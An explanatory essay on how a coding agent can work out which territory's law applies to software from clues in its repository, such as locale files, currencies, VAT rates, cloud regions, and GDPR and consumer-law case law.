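# Inferring deployment jurisdiction from evidence inside a software repository

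## What a repository can and cannot say about where software is used

Inferring deployment jurisdiction means working out from a project's files which territory's law will apply when people use the software. The task now comes up for coding agents, language models that read, edit and run code with some independence. Rules on pricing, privacy, age limits and tax differ between territories, so the same code can be lawful in one and unlawful in another. The developer who gives an agent a task may not say where the users are.

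Suppose a developer asks an agent to add personalised discounts to an online shop, so that two customers may see different prices for the same shoes. The agent opens the project and finds a German language file, prices in euros, a value added tax (VAT) rate of 19%, the cloud region us-east-1 (a group of data centres in Virginia), a .com domain, and terms of service under Delaware law. Nobody has told the agent where the shop sells, which may determine whether the new feature needs a notice to customers, some further safeguard or nothing.

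A repository is a project's stored files and the history of changes to them. A deployment is a running copy of the software that real people use, and one repository can have many. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. A clue is anything in the repository that makes one deployment jurisdiction more or less likely.

Programmers often use "deployment" in a wider sense. *The Twelve-Factor App*, a set of twelve rules for building web services, counts any running instance of an app as a "deploy" (*I. Codebase*), including staging sites, where a team rehearses a release, and the copy on each developer's own computer. So when an agent finds us-east-1 in a repository's settings, that region may belong to a staging copy that no customer ever sees.

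### Three locations

"Where the shop runs" can mean where its machines are, where the company that operates it is established, or where its customers live. These can be three different countries, and a given legal rule may depend on any of them.

The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) distinguishes where a company that provides services through a website is established from where its technology is located and where the site is accessible. Its nineteenth recital (one of the numbered explanations before the articles) places the establishment where the company pursues its economic activity. If the company has several establishments, the relevant one is the one that provides the service in question or, if that is hard to tell, the one where the company has the centre of its activities relating to the service. The recital's term "accessible" also covers many more places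 than those where the users are. People in Peru, for example, can open a .com shop even if nobody there has ever bought anything from it.

Even people who know their software well confuse where a server is with where its operator and users are. Mastodon is open-source social network software that anyone can install on a server. Mastodon's *Updating some legal features* (2025) advised server operators to check that their terms of service suit their jurisdiction, which it defined as the laws of the country where the server is located. Under that definition, an administrator in Lyon who rents a server in Virginia for a few hundred French members would check only the law of Virginia.

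Sorted by location, the shop's clues look like this:

| Clue | Location it mainly bears on | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| German language file | Users | Germany, Austria, Switzerland and German speakers elsewhere |
| Prices in euros | Users | The euro area |
| 19% VAT rate | Users, sometimes the operator | Germany, where 19% is the standard rate |
| us-east-1 | Machines | Virginia |
| .com domain | Operator or users, weakly | Nowhere in particular |
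| Terms under Delaware law | Operator | The United States |

The six clues contradict each other only if they all concern the same fact. A Delaware company that rents machines in Virginia and sells shoes to Germans would produce this same repository. So would a Munich firm whose founder copied the terms from an American template and kept the region from a hosting tutorial, or an American company that bought a German shop template last week and has not yet opened anywhere. The first two companies' customers are in Germany, and the third has no customers.

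### Why the answer is often missing by design

Good engineering practice removes much of the evidence an agent would want. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deploys, such as the site's main web address. It tells developers to keep this out of the code and in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the machine it runs on. Its test for whether they have done so is whether the code could be published at any moment without compromising credentials.

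If a team follows that rule, whatever distinguishes a German deployment from an American one is stored on the servers, and the repository holds only what the deployments share. The German language file is shared, so even a deployment that serves customers in Ohio includes it. The file is good evidence that somebody prepared for German readers at some point, but much weaker evidence that a particular deployment has German readers.

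Teams also break the rule. According to the same page, apps sometimes store configuration as constants in the code, and developers easily commit a configuration file by mistake. Much of what an agent can learn about places probably reaches the repository through such lapses, which makes the clues harder to interpret than they look. If the project is disciplined, the 19% rate is in the code because it does not vary, and the shop charges German VAT wherever it runs. In a careless project, a developer may have typed the rate in to get a test to pass, or it may be a fallback that a server setting overrides. An agent can partly resolve this by checking how the project handles other settings. If it reads its database address and domain from environment variables but has the tax rate fixed in the code, the fixed rate looks more deliberate.

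A growing number of projects include instruction files for coding agents, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and developers could use them to state where the software is used. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched 1,000 GitHub repositories to which agents had already contributed for these files. They found at least one in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. They sorted the contents into 16 categories, including build commands, tests, code style, security and ownership. None of the categories covers markets, users' locations or applicable law.

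That absence is weaker evidence than it appears, because Shanto and colleagues took their categories from earlier research and could not add new ones. *Agent READMEs* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it derived its categories from the files themselves. Its researchers started with 61 labels, merged them into 16, and then labelled 332 files by hand from a collection of 2,303. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the sample. Deployment and operations appeared in 18.4%, but the paper's example of that category is a list of automated checks on new code, with nothing about where anything runs. No category for places or law emerged here either. However, the researchers merged an early label, "Business Domain", into a general system overview, which 59.0% of the files have, and a line such as "we sell shoes in Austria" would be counted there. An agent should therefore read the overview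 before concluding that nobody recorded the market.

There is less evidence on what agents do when a requirement has left little trace in the code. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) gave the agent Claude Code eight tasks in a repository built for the purpose. The nearest thing to a legal duty was a rule that certain operations, such as data exports, must pass through an audit log, which the fictional team needed for a security audit. The logging function existed in the code, but nothing marked it as compulsory, and the agent used it in one of the three tasks that called for it. Three tasks is a very small sample, and Dillon and Varanasi work for the company whose product they were testing against the plain agent. Still, the result is what one would expect, since an agent will tend to miss a requirement that is recorded only in a document elsewhere, or not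 written down at all, without noticing that anything is missing.

### One place, several, or none yet

The question "which jurisdiction is this for?" assumes a single answer, and for many repositories there isn't one.

GitLab, which makes software for hosting repositories, licenses its technology to an independent Chinese company, JiHu. GitLab offers the JiHu edition only to customers inside China and its own Enterprise Edition to customers outside. The two editions share most of their code. According to GitLab's *Guidelines for reviewing JiHu (JH) Edition related merge requests*, the main repository contains hooks that check for a folder called jh/. Only JiHu's repository has that folder, so the program in the main repository behaves as the Enterprise Edition. Even in JiHu's repository, an environment variable can switch the program back to Enterprise behaviour. An agent working in the main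 repository will therefore find code comments about JiHu, and database changes made for JiHu, in a product that GitLab sells everywhere except China. These clues are accurately labelled, but they are not evidence that the product has Chinese customers.

Deployments of the same repository can also need different code at the same time. In *When Relevant Code Is Wrong*, Assunção and Periyathambi (2026) built a small application modelled on a problem at a large online marketplace. Its US deployment had moved to a new way of serving data, while its European deployment had moved and then gone back to the old one. Its Asia-Pacific deployment was partly switched over, with no record of which users were affected. All three had the same files, but the right code for an agent to imitate depended on which deployment the task was for. Preferring recent material did not help. For the task set after the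 European rollback, a filter that kept only the last 180 days left four items, all wrong for Europe.

They propose a tool that labels each piece of evidence valid, invalid or unknown for a named deployment. Its perfect score means little because they wrote both the test and the rules that defined a correct answer. The "unknown" label is still useful because it is often the accurate one for evidence in a repository. But the tool needs a named deployment to start from, and the agent in the shop doesn't have one. They call it "an open question" whether an agent could work out from raw configuration files which code applies.

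Some developers do not know where their software will run and cannot find out. Mastodon's developer operates two servers and says it has "no way or interest in dictating rules" for the others (Kollmann 2026, *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*). Since version 4.4, administrators have been able to set a minimum age for new accounts, potentially to comply with local law. The developer chose 16 for its own two servers, and other administrators choose their own number or none. An agent editing Mastodon's sign-up page cannot find the jurisdiction in the repository, because each administrator supplies it later. The developer's own legal texts can also mislead. When it published terms of service in 2025, some in the community could not tell whether the terms covered the whole network or only those two servers, and an agent that finds a legal text beside shared code can have the same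 difficulty.

A library, a package of shared code that other programs include, runs only inside somebody else's deployment. Legal features in such a shared component reveal little about where any one copy runs. It's FOSS's *Systemd's New Feature Brings Age Verification Option to Linux* reports that systemd, a component of most major Linux distributions, gained an optional birth-date field in response to laws in California, Colorado and Brazil. A computer in Norway that runs one of those distributions can have the field too. The laws also change, and Techlore's *California Age Verification* reports that California has exempted Linux from its statute.

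The shop could belong to any of these groups. One merchant's logo and product list suggest a single operator and probably a short list of countries. Separate settings for several storefronts suggest several jurisdictions. A placeholder where the merchant's name should go means the project may be a template for sale. In that case, the agent is writing code for shops that do not exist yet, and the correct finding is "none yet".

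### The order of work

It is tempting to begin by counting clues. For the shop that gives three for Germany, two for the United States and one for nowhere, and the count is worthless, because it adds up facts about customers, machines and a company as if they were votes on one question. A better order is this:

1. Identify the location that the rule depends on. Lawyers call the fact that makes a territory's law apply the connecting factor. If the rule on personalised prices depends on where the customers are, us-east-1 drops out almost entirely. For a rule about where a company stores its data, it might be the best clue in the repository.
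2. Collect the clues that bear on that location, including any that point the other way. In the shop this means looking past the language file for delivery countries, payment methods and postcode checks, and reading whatever overview or instruction file the developers left.
3. Check the provenance of each clue, which is to say who added it, when, and from what source. Some will turn out to be default values, settings that a framework, template or model supplied and that nobody on the project chose.
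4. Weigh the clues together. If the German file, the euro prices and the 19% rate all arrived in one commit (a single recorded change) from one shop template, they are close to being one clue.
5. Decide what to do: ask the developer, leave a conditional warning ("if this shop sells to consumers in Germany, then..."), meet the stricter rule everywhere, or carry on. In an unattended run there is nobody available to ask, so the choice narrows.

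Tests of legal skill in code can skip most of the work of inferring jurisdiction. The benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) gives the model a target law along with the code and checks each item against that one statute, so a model could score well without working out which country's law applied.

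## Finding out which location the rule depends on

Before the agent in the shoe shop uses its six clues to infer the jurisdiction, it should check whether the jurisdiction would change what it tells the developer. Suppose that, while writing the discount feature, it notices that the checkout writes customers' full card numbers to a log file, or that a rounding error charges people slightly more than the displayed price. The developer needs to hear about either problem wherever the customers live. The agent can test this by imagining that the shop sells only in Germany, then that it sells only in Ohio, and checking whether its remark would differ. If it wouldn't, the agent should make the remark without considering jurisdiction.

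Many concerns are partly general and partly local. Suppose the discount code gives smaller discounts to people with addresses in poorer districts. Most developers would want to know that in any country, because they probably didn't intend it and customers who find out will be angry. Local law determines whether the shop must also print a notice beside the price and how the notice must be worded. The agent can raise the issue of smaller discounts at once and investigate only the notice requirement.

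### Reading a rule for its connecting factor

For the local part, the agent needs the rule's connecting factor, which is the fact that ties a situation to a jurisdiction. Legislators often put it near the start of a statute under a heading such as "territorial scope". Sometimes it is in the definitions, which may define "business" as a business that operates in a particular state. A rule may have one connecting factor, several alternatives, or several that must all be present.

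The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has alternatives. It matters to the shop because personalised discounts involve processing personal data, which covers almost anything one can do with information about an identifiable person. As Pinsent Masons' *Ruling heightens risk of UK data and defamation claims for US media* summarises Article 3, the regulation applies in these situations:

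- **Establishment, Article 3(1).** The processing takes place in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing itself happens.
- **Offering, Article 3(2)(a).** An operator without an EU establishment processes data about people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services.
- **Monitoring, Article 3(2)(b).** An operator without an EU establishment processes data about people in the EU in connection with monitoring their behaviour there.

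An "establishment" can be very small. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), which set out the common reading of the EU's data protection authorities, describe it as real and effective activity through stable arrangements. For a company that works online, a single employee or agent in the EU may be enough. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough on its own, and an employee in the EU is not enough if the processing has nothing to do with that employee's activities.

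In one of the Board's examples, which resembles the shop, a company in China runs an online store and processes all its personal data there, but its Berlin office leads its marketing to EU customers. The Board considers the Berlin office's work inseparable from the processing because the marketing helps make the store profitable, so the GDPR applies. An agent that read only the store's cloud settings would find only Chinese regions and probably conclude that European law did not apply.

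Machine location counted for more under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. An operator based elsewhere could come under EU data protection law by using equipment in the EU. The European Data Protection Board notes that Article 3 of the GDPR no longer mentions equipment. Plenty of older legal commentary still does, so a language model trained on it could give a server in Frankfurt more weight than current law does.

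The Board also stresses that Article 3 applies to a particular processing activity rather than to a person or company. In the example of the Delaware company that sells shoes to Germans, the GDPR probably covers the discount feature, which uses German shoppers' browsing history. The same repository might also contain a staff rota for a Delaware warehouse or a wholesale portal that only American retailers can log into, and the GDPR may not cover either. An agent should therefore ask whether the GDPR applies to the feature it is changing, rather than to the whole company.

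The Munich firm, by contrast, has an establishment in the EU. If it runs the discounts as part of that establishment's activities, the GDPR covers them wherever the customer is, in Ohio as well as in Hamburg. Whether the GDPR applies to the same discount code may therefore depend on the customers' location for one operator and on the offices' location for the other.

The agent's task may itself involve monitoring, which can bring a shop under the GDPR. Recital 24 of the GDPR counts tracking people on the internet as monitoring, particularly when the operator profiles them to make decisions about them or predict their preferences. A discount engine that tracks which shoes a visitor looks at and then sets that visitor's price fits this description well, while a plain catalogue doesn't. An American shop that has some German visitors but makes no effort to attract them could therefore be outside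 the GDPR before the agent adds such an engine and arguably inside it afterwards.

### What counts as directing business at a country

The offering route and much of European consumer law depend on whether the operator deliberately targeted people in a territory. The usual starting point is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), published on the legal database BAILII, which concerned two disputes. In one, Mr Pammer, a consumer in Austria, had booked a freighter voyage with a German shipping company after finding the voyage on an intermediary's website. In the other, Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, had reserved rooms online at an Austrian hotel.

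Both cases were about which country's courts could hear them. If the trader had "directed" its activities to the consumer's country, the consumer could insist on the courts at home. The Court held that a trader does this when, before any contract with that consumer, its website and overall activity show that it was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers there. It then listed evidence that can show this and evidence that can't:

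| Can be evidence of directing business to another country | Not enough |
|---|---|
| Naming the countries where the trader offers its goods or services | A website that people in the country can open |
| Paying a search engine to bring in customers from other countries | An email or street address |
| A telephone number with an international dialling code | A telephone number without one |
| A language or currency other than the usual one of the trader's country | The usual language or currency of the trader's country |
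| A top-level domain (the last part of a web address, such as .de) of another country | |
| Mention of customers from various countries, for instance in reviews | |
| Directions for travelling to the trader from other countries | |

The Court left the list open and allowed items to be combined. It counted the international nature of a business as evidence, but not as enough by itself, since the shipping company could have sold voyages to the Far East only to Germans. In its reasoning, it also accepted neutral domains such as .com, though .com is so common that it is weak evidence.

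Contact details don't show which market a trader is targeting, because customers in the trader's own country need them too and EU law requires every online seller to provide some of them. Likewise, an agent learns nothing about a repository's market from finding an item that every shop of that kind would have wherever it sells.

Whether a language or currency counts as evidence that a trader directs business abroad depends on where the trader is. German text and euro prices are foreign to the Delaware company, so they are evidence that it directs business to Germany or its neighbours. The Munich firm would use the same language and currency to sell at home, so they don't show that it seeks customers abroad. An agent therefore needs some idea of where the operator is before it can decide how much legal weight the euro prices carry as evidence about customers.

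The Court's final answer also refers to a foreign language or currency "with the possibility of making and confirming the reservation in that other language". A German home page with an English checkout is therefore weaker evidence than a shop that works in German through to the order confirmation. An agent can check in the code which screens the German language file covers and whether the shop offers German to visitors at all.

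The European Data Protection Board uses *Pammer* to interpret the GDPR's offering route, although the case was not about data protection. The Board accepts that "directing" activities and "offering" goods are different ideas, but its list of factors draws heavily on the Court's and adds delivery to EU countries. That addition is useful to an agent because a shop's code often has to list the countries the shop ships to. The Board assesses the factors together, since several of them may prove little alone.

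### Signs of customers, and facts that courts count

The euro prices in the shop suggest where its customers are, and they are also one of the facts a court considers when deciding whether the shop directs its business to the euro area. A German delivery address in a list of past orders would be much stronger evidence of a German customer, but weaker evidence of whether the shop sought that customer out.

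Different places can fill these roles, as in *Soriano v Forensic News*, a dispute in the English courts. Forensic News is an American news site that published articles about Walter Soriano, a British citizen living in the UK. He sued in London, partly under the GDPR. Because the defendants were in the United States, he needed permission to serve the claim on them there, which required him to show a real prospect of proving that the GDPR applied.

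The High Court refused permission for the data protection claim in January 2021. Mr Justice Jay considered it relevant that the site had no employees or representatives in the UK. UK readers made up 4.57% of visitors to the site and 35.9% of visitors to one article, but Pinsent Masons quote him as finding that this "could not begin to satisfy" the establishment test. Nor did he find it sufficient that the site had "less than a handful" of UK subscriptions, which people could cancel at any time. On the separate test of offering goods or services, the law firm Wiggin reports that he did not accept that the site was targeting the UK just because it was a possible shipping destination.

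In December 2021 the Court of Appeal disagreed. The site had posted on Twitter that readers in the UK and EU could subscribe in pounds or euros through Patreon, a platform for paying creators. Pinsent Masons report that Patreon subscriptions supplied more than 80% of its income. *Soriano's successful appeal on the GDPR jurisdictional gateway* (Geert, 2022) reports that the offer produced only six subscriptions in the UK and EU combined. Lord Justice Warby thought the small number irrelevant because the defendants had done more than make their journalism accessible over the internet.

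An agent that treated the currencies only as signs would have predicted poorly, because almost nobody paid in pounds or euros. Yet the claim could go ahead in large part because the seller offered those currencies. This is consistent with *Pammer*, where the Court of Justice noted that the European Parliament had rejected wording that required a trader to direct its activity to other countries "in a substantial way". A court therefore need not find any minimum volume of sales.

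*Soriano* is weaker authority than some headlines suggested, because the Court of Appeal decided only that the point was arguable. It wanted the UK's data protection regulator invited to help interpret the law at any later hearing. Its reasoning on establishment was also odd. The legal site datenrecht.ch found it surprising that subscriptions could amount to an establishment, and thought the offer belonged under the targeting test. Geert thought Warby relied "somewhat excessively" on the Board's guidelines. According to 5RB's *Landmark GDPR appeal allowed in Soriano v Forensic News LLC & ors*, a note from the chambers of Soriano's own barristers, the court also found a sufficient case under the offering and monitoring routes. So the currency offer would probably have counted under another route even if establishment was the wrong one.

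Experienced judges looked at the same tweet and the same few subscriptions and came to opposite conclusions about whether the claim had a real prospect of success. An agent that finds two or three such facts in a repository should therefore report that the GDPR may apply and explain why, without claiming that it does. It should also distinguish sterling prices from euro prices, because since Brexit a sterling price bears on the UK's own version of the GDPR, which has much the same text, and a euro price bears on the EU's.

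An agent should treat a default value differently depending on which of the two roles it plays. A euro setting that came with a template is weak evidence that the shop has European customers. But once the shop is open, visitors see prices in euros wherever the setting came from, and a court may take those prices into account. The owner could reply that an unnoticed default shows no intention to do business in Europe. That argument might work, but it is harder to win because the Court of Justice looked at what was apparent from the website and the trader's activity. Before the shop opens, the setting has no such legal effect because there are no visitors.

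The agent's own work can also create the connecting factor, which a search of the existing code would not reveal. If a developer asks it to add pounds to the list of currencies, the change creates one of the facts the Court of Appeal relied on, even though it may look like formatting. One sentence to the developer is enough, such as "offering prices in pounds may help to bring this shop under UK data protection law".

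### What a repository cannot show about an establishment

The establishment route depends more on facts outside the code. *Weltimmo* (2015), the Court of Justice's leading case on small establishments, concerned a company registered in Slovakia that ran websites advertising property in Hungary. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it, and the question was whether Hungarian law applied. The Court decided the case under the 1995 directive, but the European Data Protection Board still relies on the ruling to interpret the GDPR.

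For the first part of the test, real and effective activity in Hungary, the Court pointed to the websites, which advertised Hungarian property in Hungarian. For the second, stable arrangements, it pointed to a bank account, a letter box, and a representative in Hungary who collected debts and represented the company in proceedings. Inside Privacy's *Weltimmo CJEU rules on applicable law* adds that one representative can be enough in some circumstances and that the activity can be "minimal". Hunton's *CJEU applies broad territorial scope to EU data protection law* notes that the nationality of the advertisers, whose personal data was at issue, was irrelevant.

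An agent working on Weltimmo's code could easily have found the Hungarian text and listings. It might also have found the bank account in an invoice template or the letter box on a contact page, but it would have been much less likely to find the representative. A repository can therefore give good evidence for the activity part of the test while leaving the local presence part open, and the agent shouldn't treat missing evidence of a local presence as a sign that there is none.

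The Court's ruling was also conditional on the Hungarian courts confirming the facts. Agence Europe's *Courts sets out national data protection agencies cross border competence* makes this clearer than reports that Hungarian law simply applied. An agent could have accurately reported that "Hungarian law applies if the company has someone acting for it there", and the developer could have checked that condition in a minute.

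### Rules about where data is stored

The cloud region matters more to India's rule on payment data. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) directed payment system providers to store all data relating to their payment systems only in India, and gave them six months to comply. The data includes full details of each transaction. If part of a payment is foreign, providers may also store the data on that part abroad.

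Whether this rule applies depends on who the operator is and what it has permission to do. The machines' location determines only whether the operator complies. In a set of questions and answers under the same title, the Reserve Bank of India explains that the direction binds all banks operating in India and the providers it has authorised to operate payment systems there. The direction also covers transactions through the payment gateways and other vendors they engage.

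That distinction reverses the meaning of a clue. Suppose an agent working on a payment service finds that its only storage region is us-east-1. If the agent treats the region as a sign of the applicable law, it will conclude that the service is American and that Indian rules don't apply. But if the service is an authorised Indian payment provider, that setting may breach Indian rules. The agent should first look for evidence of the connecting factor, such as connections to Indian payment networks or a reference to a Reserve Bank authorisation, and then use the region to check compliance.

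Even then, a foreign region doesn't prove a breach. The Reserve Bank of India allows providers to process payments abroad if they bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours of the payment, whichever is earlier. The agent would have to find out how long the Virginia machines keep the data. A nightly deletion job might satisfy the rule, but a weekly one would not.

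The GDPR has the same structure to a lesser degree. If the regulation applies, storing data in Virginia makes its rules on sending personal data out of the EU relevant, but the storage location doesn't determine whether the regulation applies. For the shoe shop, us-east-1 may therefore matter later, when considering data transfers.

### A court's power and the law it applies

Several of these cases were about which court could hear a dispute, which is separate from which law decides it. A court can have power over a foreign company but apply another country's law, or find that the company broke no law. An agent that treats a ruling on a court's power as a ruling on the law will report duties that no court has found.

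*Briskin v Shopify*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in April 2025, makes it easy to make this mistake. Brandon Briskin bought clothes on his phone in California from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on his phone, collected his data and used it to build a profile of him. A lower court dismissed the case, ruling that it had no power over Shopify because Shopify did the same thing to customers everywhere and had not singled out California.

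The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that a company with a national audience can still aim its conduct at one state, and that a plaintiff need not show that the company gave that state special attention. According to Briskin, Shopify knew that his phone was in California when it took the data or soon afterwards. The court's test is looser than the one in *Pammer*, which requires the trader to have been ready to do business with consumers in the particular country.

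The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether Shopify had broken California's privacy laws, so an agent can't cite *Briskin* to tell a developer that those laws cover every shop a Californian visits. The case gives one reason to notice code that looks up a visitor's location. Such code is evidence that the operator knows where its customers are, which may affect both whether a court has power over the operator and whether a law protecting people in a particular state applies.

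For consumer contracts in the EU, the two questions are unusually closely related. Article 6 of a separate regulation, Rome I, normally applies the law of the consumer's home country if the trader directs activities there. The parties may choose another law, but their choice can't remove protection that the consumer's home law makes mandatory, so the shop's terms under Delaware law don't settle which consumer rules a German buyer can rely on. In *Pammer*, the Court noted that the legislature wanted the two regulations to be consistent, and a recital of Rome I repeats that a merely accessible website is not enough. The Court's list is therefore a sensible guide to the governing law as well.

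### The discount feature

The developer asked for personalised discounts, and at least two laws require a notice about personalised prices. One is the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019. Since 28 May 2022, it has required traders to tell consumers, before a distance contract, if they personalised the price through automated decision-making. The directive doesn't prescribe the wording of the notice. The requirement isn't aimed at prices that change only with demand, so a sale that starts for everybody at midnight doesn't need a notice.

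New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a seller that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the exact words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The law took effect on 10 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A law this recent may well change, so an agent that can search the web should read the current text before it writes the notice.

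The EU duty applies to the shop through national law, in this case Germany's. For the Delaware company, the connecting factor is that it directs its business to German consumers. The German text and euro prices both count as evidence of this, and the 19% VAT rate is at least a further sign. The Munich firm sells to Germans from Germany, so German consumer law governs those sales without any need to consult the *Pammer* list. If the agent can't decide between these two explanations of the repository, it can stop, because the notice is due either way. The answer differs only under the third explanation, that the shop is a template that has not yet opened, and the best way to test that is to look for signs that the shop is in use.

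New York's law applies only if the business is based in New York or does business there, and also shows the personalised price to a consumer in New York. None of the six clues, including us-east-1 and the Delaware terms, is good evidence of either condition. The agent should look for delivery to the United States, a list of US states in the address form, or New York sales tax.

If the agent finds that the shop ships to all 50 states, it needs to consider the New York notice as well as the German one, and it may need to show different notices to different customers. The German clues aren't evidence against this, since a shop can sell in both places. If the delivery list contains only Germany and Austria, the New York law doesn't matter in practice, and the agent can go on to the German notice.

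The same approach works for the other rules in this section:

| Rule | Connecting factor | Clues that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, establishment | An establishment in the EU, with processing in the context of its activities | Company address, local staff or representatives, bank details; not the cloud region |
| GDPR, offering | Offering goods or services to people in the EU | Delivery countries, languages and currencies foreign to the operator, dialling codes |
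| GDPR, monitoring | Monitoring the behaviour of people while they are in the EU | Tracking and profiling code, together with signs of users in the EU |
| EU notice of personalised prices | Sales to consumers in the trader's own EU country, or in one to which it directs business | Delivery countries, translated checkout, currency, operator's address |
| New York notice of personalised prices | A business based or active in New York, and a consumer in New York who sees the price | US delivery, state list in the address form, New York sales tax |
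| Reserve Bank of India direction | A bank in India or an authorised payment system provider, including its vendors | Authorisation references, Indian payment networks; the cloud region shows compliance |

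## What language, currency and tax settings say about customers

Three of the shoe shop's six clues relate to its customers: the German language file, the euro prices and the 19% VAT rate. Each fits several countries, and each could be in the repository even if nobody decided to sell in Germany.

### Language files and locale codes

A project usually keeps its translations in a folder such as locales/ or i18n/ (short for "internationalisation"), with one file per language, for example de.json. Android apps use folders such as values-de, and iPhone apps use de.lproj. The "de" is a locale, a code for a language, sometimes a script, and often a territory, in that order. For example, de means German, de-AT means German as used in Austria, and sr-Latn means Serbian in Latin letters. The last part can also stand for a group of countries, as in es-419 for Latin American Spanish.

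The locale code `de` on its own specifies German but no country. Locale Planet's *ICU Locale “German” (de)*, which shows the data that many programs use to format text, lists the country as "(none)" and the currency as XXX, the code for no currency. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard locale data (CLDR), lists variants of German for Austria, Belgium, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

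Most German speakers live in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Wikipedia's *List of territorial entities where German is an official language* gives about 75.1 million native speakers in Germany, 8.0 million in Austria and 5.3 million in Switzerland, so Germany has roughly 85% of the three countries' total. Germany is therefore a fair first guess for where a single German-speaking customer lives, but a worse guess for which country a shop serves, because a shop can serve all three from one German language file. Imminent's *To which language should you translate to localize in the DACH market?*, from a translation company, treats the three countries as a single market of more than 100 million people.

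The locale code pt-BR points to Brazil, the only large country that writes Brazilian Portuguese. Portugal has its own code, pt-PT. A bare pt is ambiguous, but software may fill in a country. CLDR includes a table for completing partial locale codes, which expands pt to Brazil, de to Germany and en to the United States. If a program saves the expanded code, the repository will contain a country code that nobody on the project chose.

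The words inside a language file can be more informative than its name. Swiss writers don't use the letter ß, so a shoe shop whose German file has "Schuhgrösse" instead of "Schuhgröße" probably had a Swiss translator. "Jänner" for January suggests an Austrian one. The agent should also check whether German is the project's original language. If the page templates contain German text and the English file is the translation, the developers probably wrote for German speakers first, which is stronger evidence than a German file translated from English.

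Translations in open-source projects are even weaker evidence of where customers are, because volunteers supply many of them. Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, comes with translations for 100 languages, including Esperanto, Interlingua and Ido, which have no territory. A volunteer's file shows that one person wanted the software in that language. The project's history often reveals that a translation came from a volunteer, because the commits come from a translation platform or from someone who changed nothing else in the project.

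### Framework defaults for language and time zone

Django's default settings can be mistaken for evidence about a site's customers. Django's *Settings* documents the default value of every core setting, and Debian's *global_settings.py*, a copy of the defaults file from version 6.0.2, sets the time zone to "America/Chicago" and the language to "en-us". A site that doesn't override these defaults runs on Chicago time in American English, wherever its users live. The same file puts short dates in the American month-day-year order and lists 100 languages, so a site that never restricts the list appears to support them all.

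The command that starts a new Django project writes a settings file with the language en-us and the time zone UTC, the world reference time, so the agent can't infer anything about a project's users from those two values. For example, a settings file hosted by GRNET, the Greek research network, still has en-us. "America/Chicago" is harder to interpret because early versions of Django wrote it into each new project. It is probably a leftover default in a project from 2010, but somebody probably typed it in a project from 2025.

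Django never sets the time zone to "Europe/Vienna" by default, so somebody chose it, though perhaps only to make the error logs readable in the office. The agent can check what uses the setting. It is evidence about customers if the shop uses it to send them a sale reminder at six in the evening Vienna time, but about the operator or the developers if it only schedules the nightly backup.

### App-store listings

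An app's repository may also contain the text of its app store page. fastlane, an open-source tool for releasing apps, keeps iPhone listings in folders such as fastlane/metadata/de-DE/ and Android listings in fastlane/metadata/android/de-DE/. According to fastlane's *deliver* documentation, the setup command for iPhone apps fills these folders from the existing App Store page, so they can start as an accurate copy of the public listing.

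The app stores require the "DE" in those folder names, so it is poor evidence that the customers are in Germany. Apple's *Managing metadata in your app by using locale shortcodes* lists the 50 languages available for a listing, and German appears only as de-DE. Google's *Translate and localize your app* also lists only de-DE for German. A Viennese taxi firm with no customers outside Austria must therefore file its German text under de-DE in both stores. Apple's only code for Arabic is ar-SA, which makes an Egyptian app look Saudi. Its only Spanish codes are es-ES and es-MX, so a Chilean app will probably look Mexican.

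The territory in a locale code is informative only if the developer could have picked another one. The App Store and Google Play both offer pt-BR and pt-PT, so a developer who used pt-BR chose Brazilian Portuguese over European Portuguese. Google Play also offers en-IN, which few people would choose over en-US or en-GB unless they had Indian readers in mind.

Developers also add country codes by rule. In the forum thread *Fdroid localisation rules/list of supported locales*, a developer describes copying translations from an online platform into listing folders, with German going to de-DE and Bengali to bn-BD. BD stands for Bangladesh, although Bengali is also a major language of India. An en-US folder may be compulsory, since IzzyOnDroid, a catalogue of Android apps, requires one as the fallback for missing languages.

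Some listing folders exist because adding them took almost no effort. Weblate's *App store metadata files* explains how to connect the translation platform directly to the Android folders so that its translators can work on the listing. A fastlane plugin described on The Ruby Toolbox machine-translates listing text into all supported languages with one command. Coding agents also create such folders. *Android Release Notes Structure*, by hitoshura25, gives agents instructions for setting them up and suggests ten common locales, including de-DE and pt-BR.

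Google offers free machine translation of app listings. Its help page lists ten languages, while Google's *Store listings* advertises 29. Google can also use its Gemini models to translate the text inside an app after the developer uploads the app. These translations don't need to be in the repository, so a missing German file doesn't show that an Android app has no German version.

None of this establishes where the app is on sale, because developers set that on the stores' own websites, separately from the languages. Apple's *Manage availability for your app on the App Store* requires developers to select all 175 countries or regions, or provide a specific list, before Apple reviews the app. Google's *Distribute app releases to specific countries* describes a similar list in its Play Console. The Android half of fastlane, *supply*, has no parameter for countries of sale, so even a team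 that automates its releases with it leaves that list out of the repository. If the agent has access to the App Store account, it can query Apple's records for the list of storefronts, using the method described in Apple's *Territories*.

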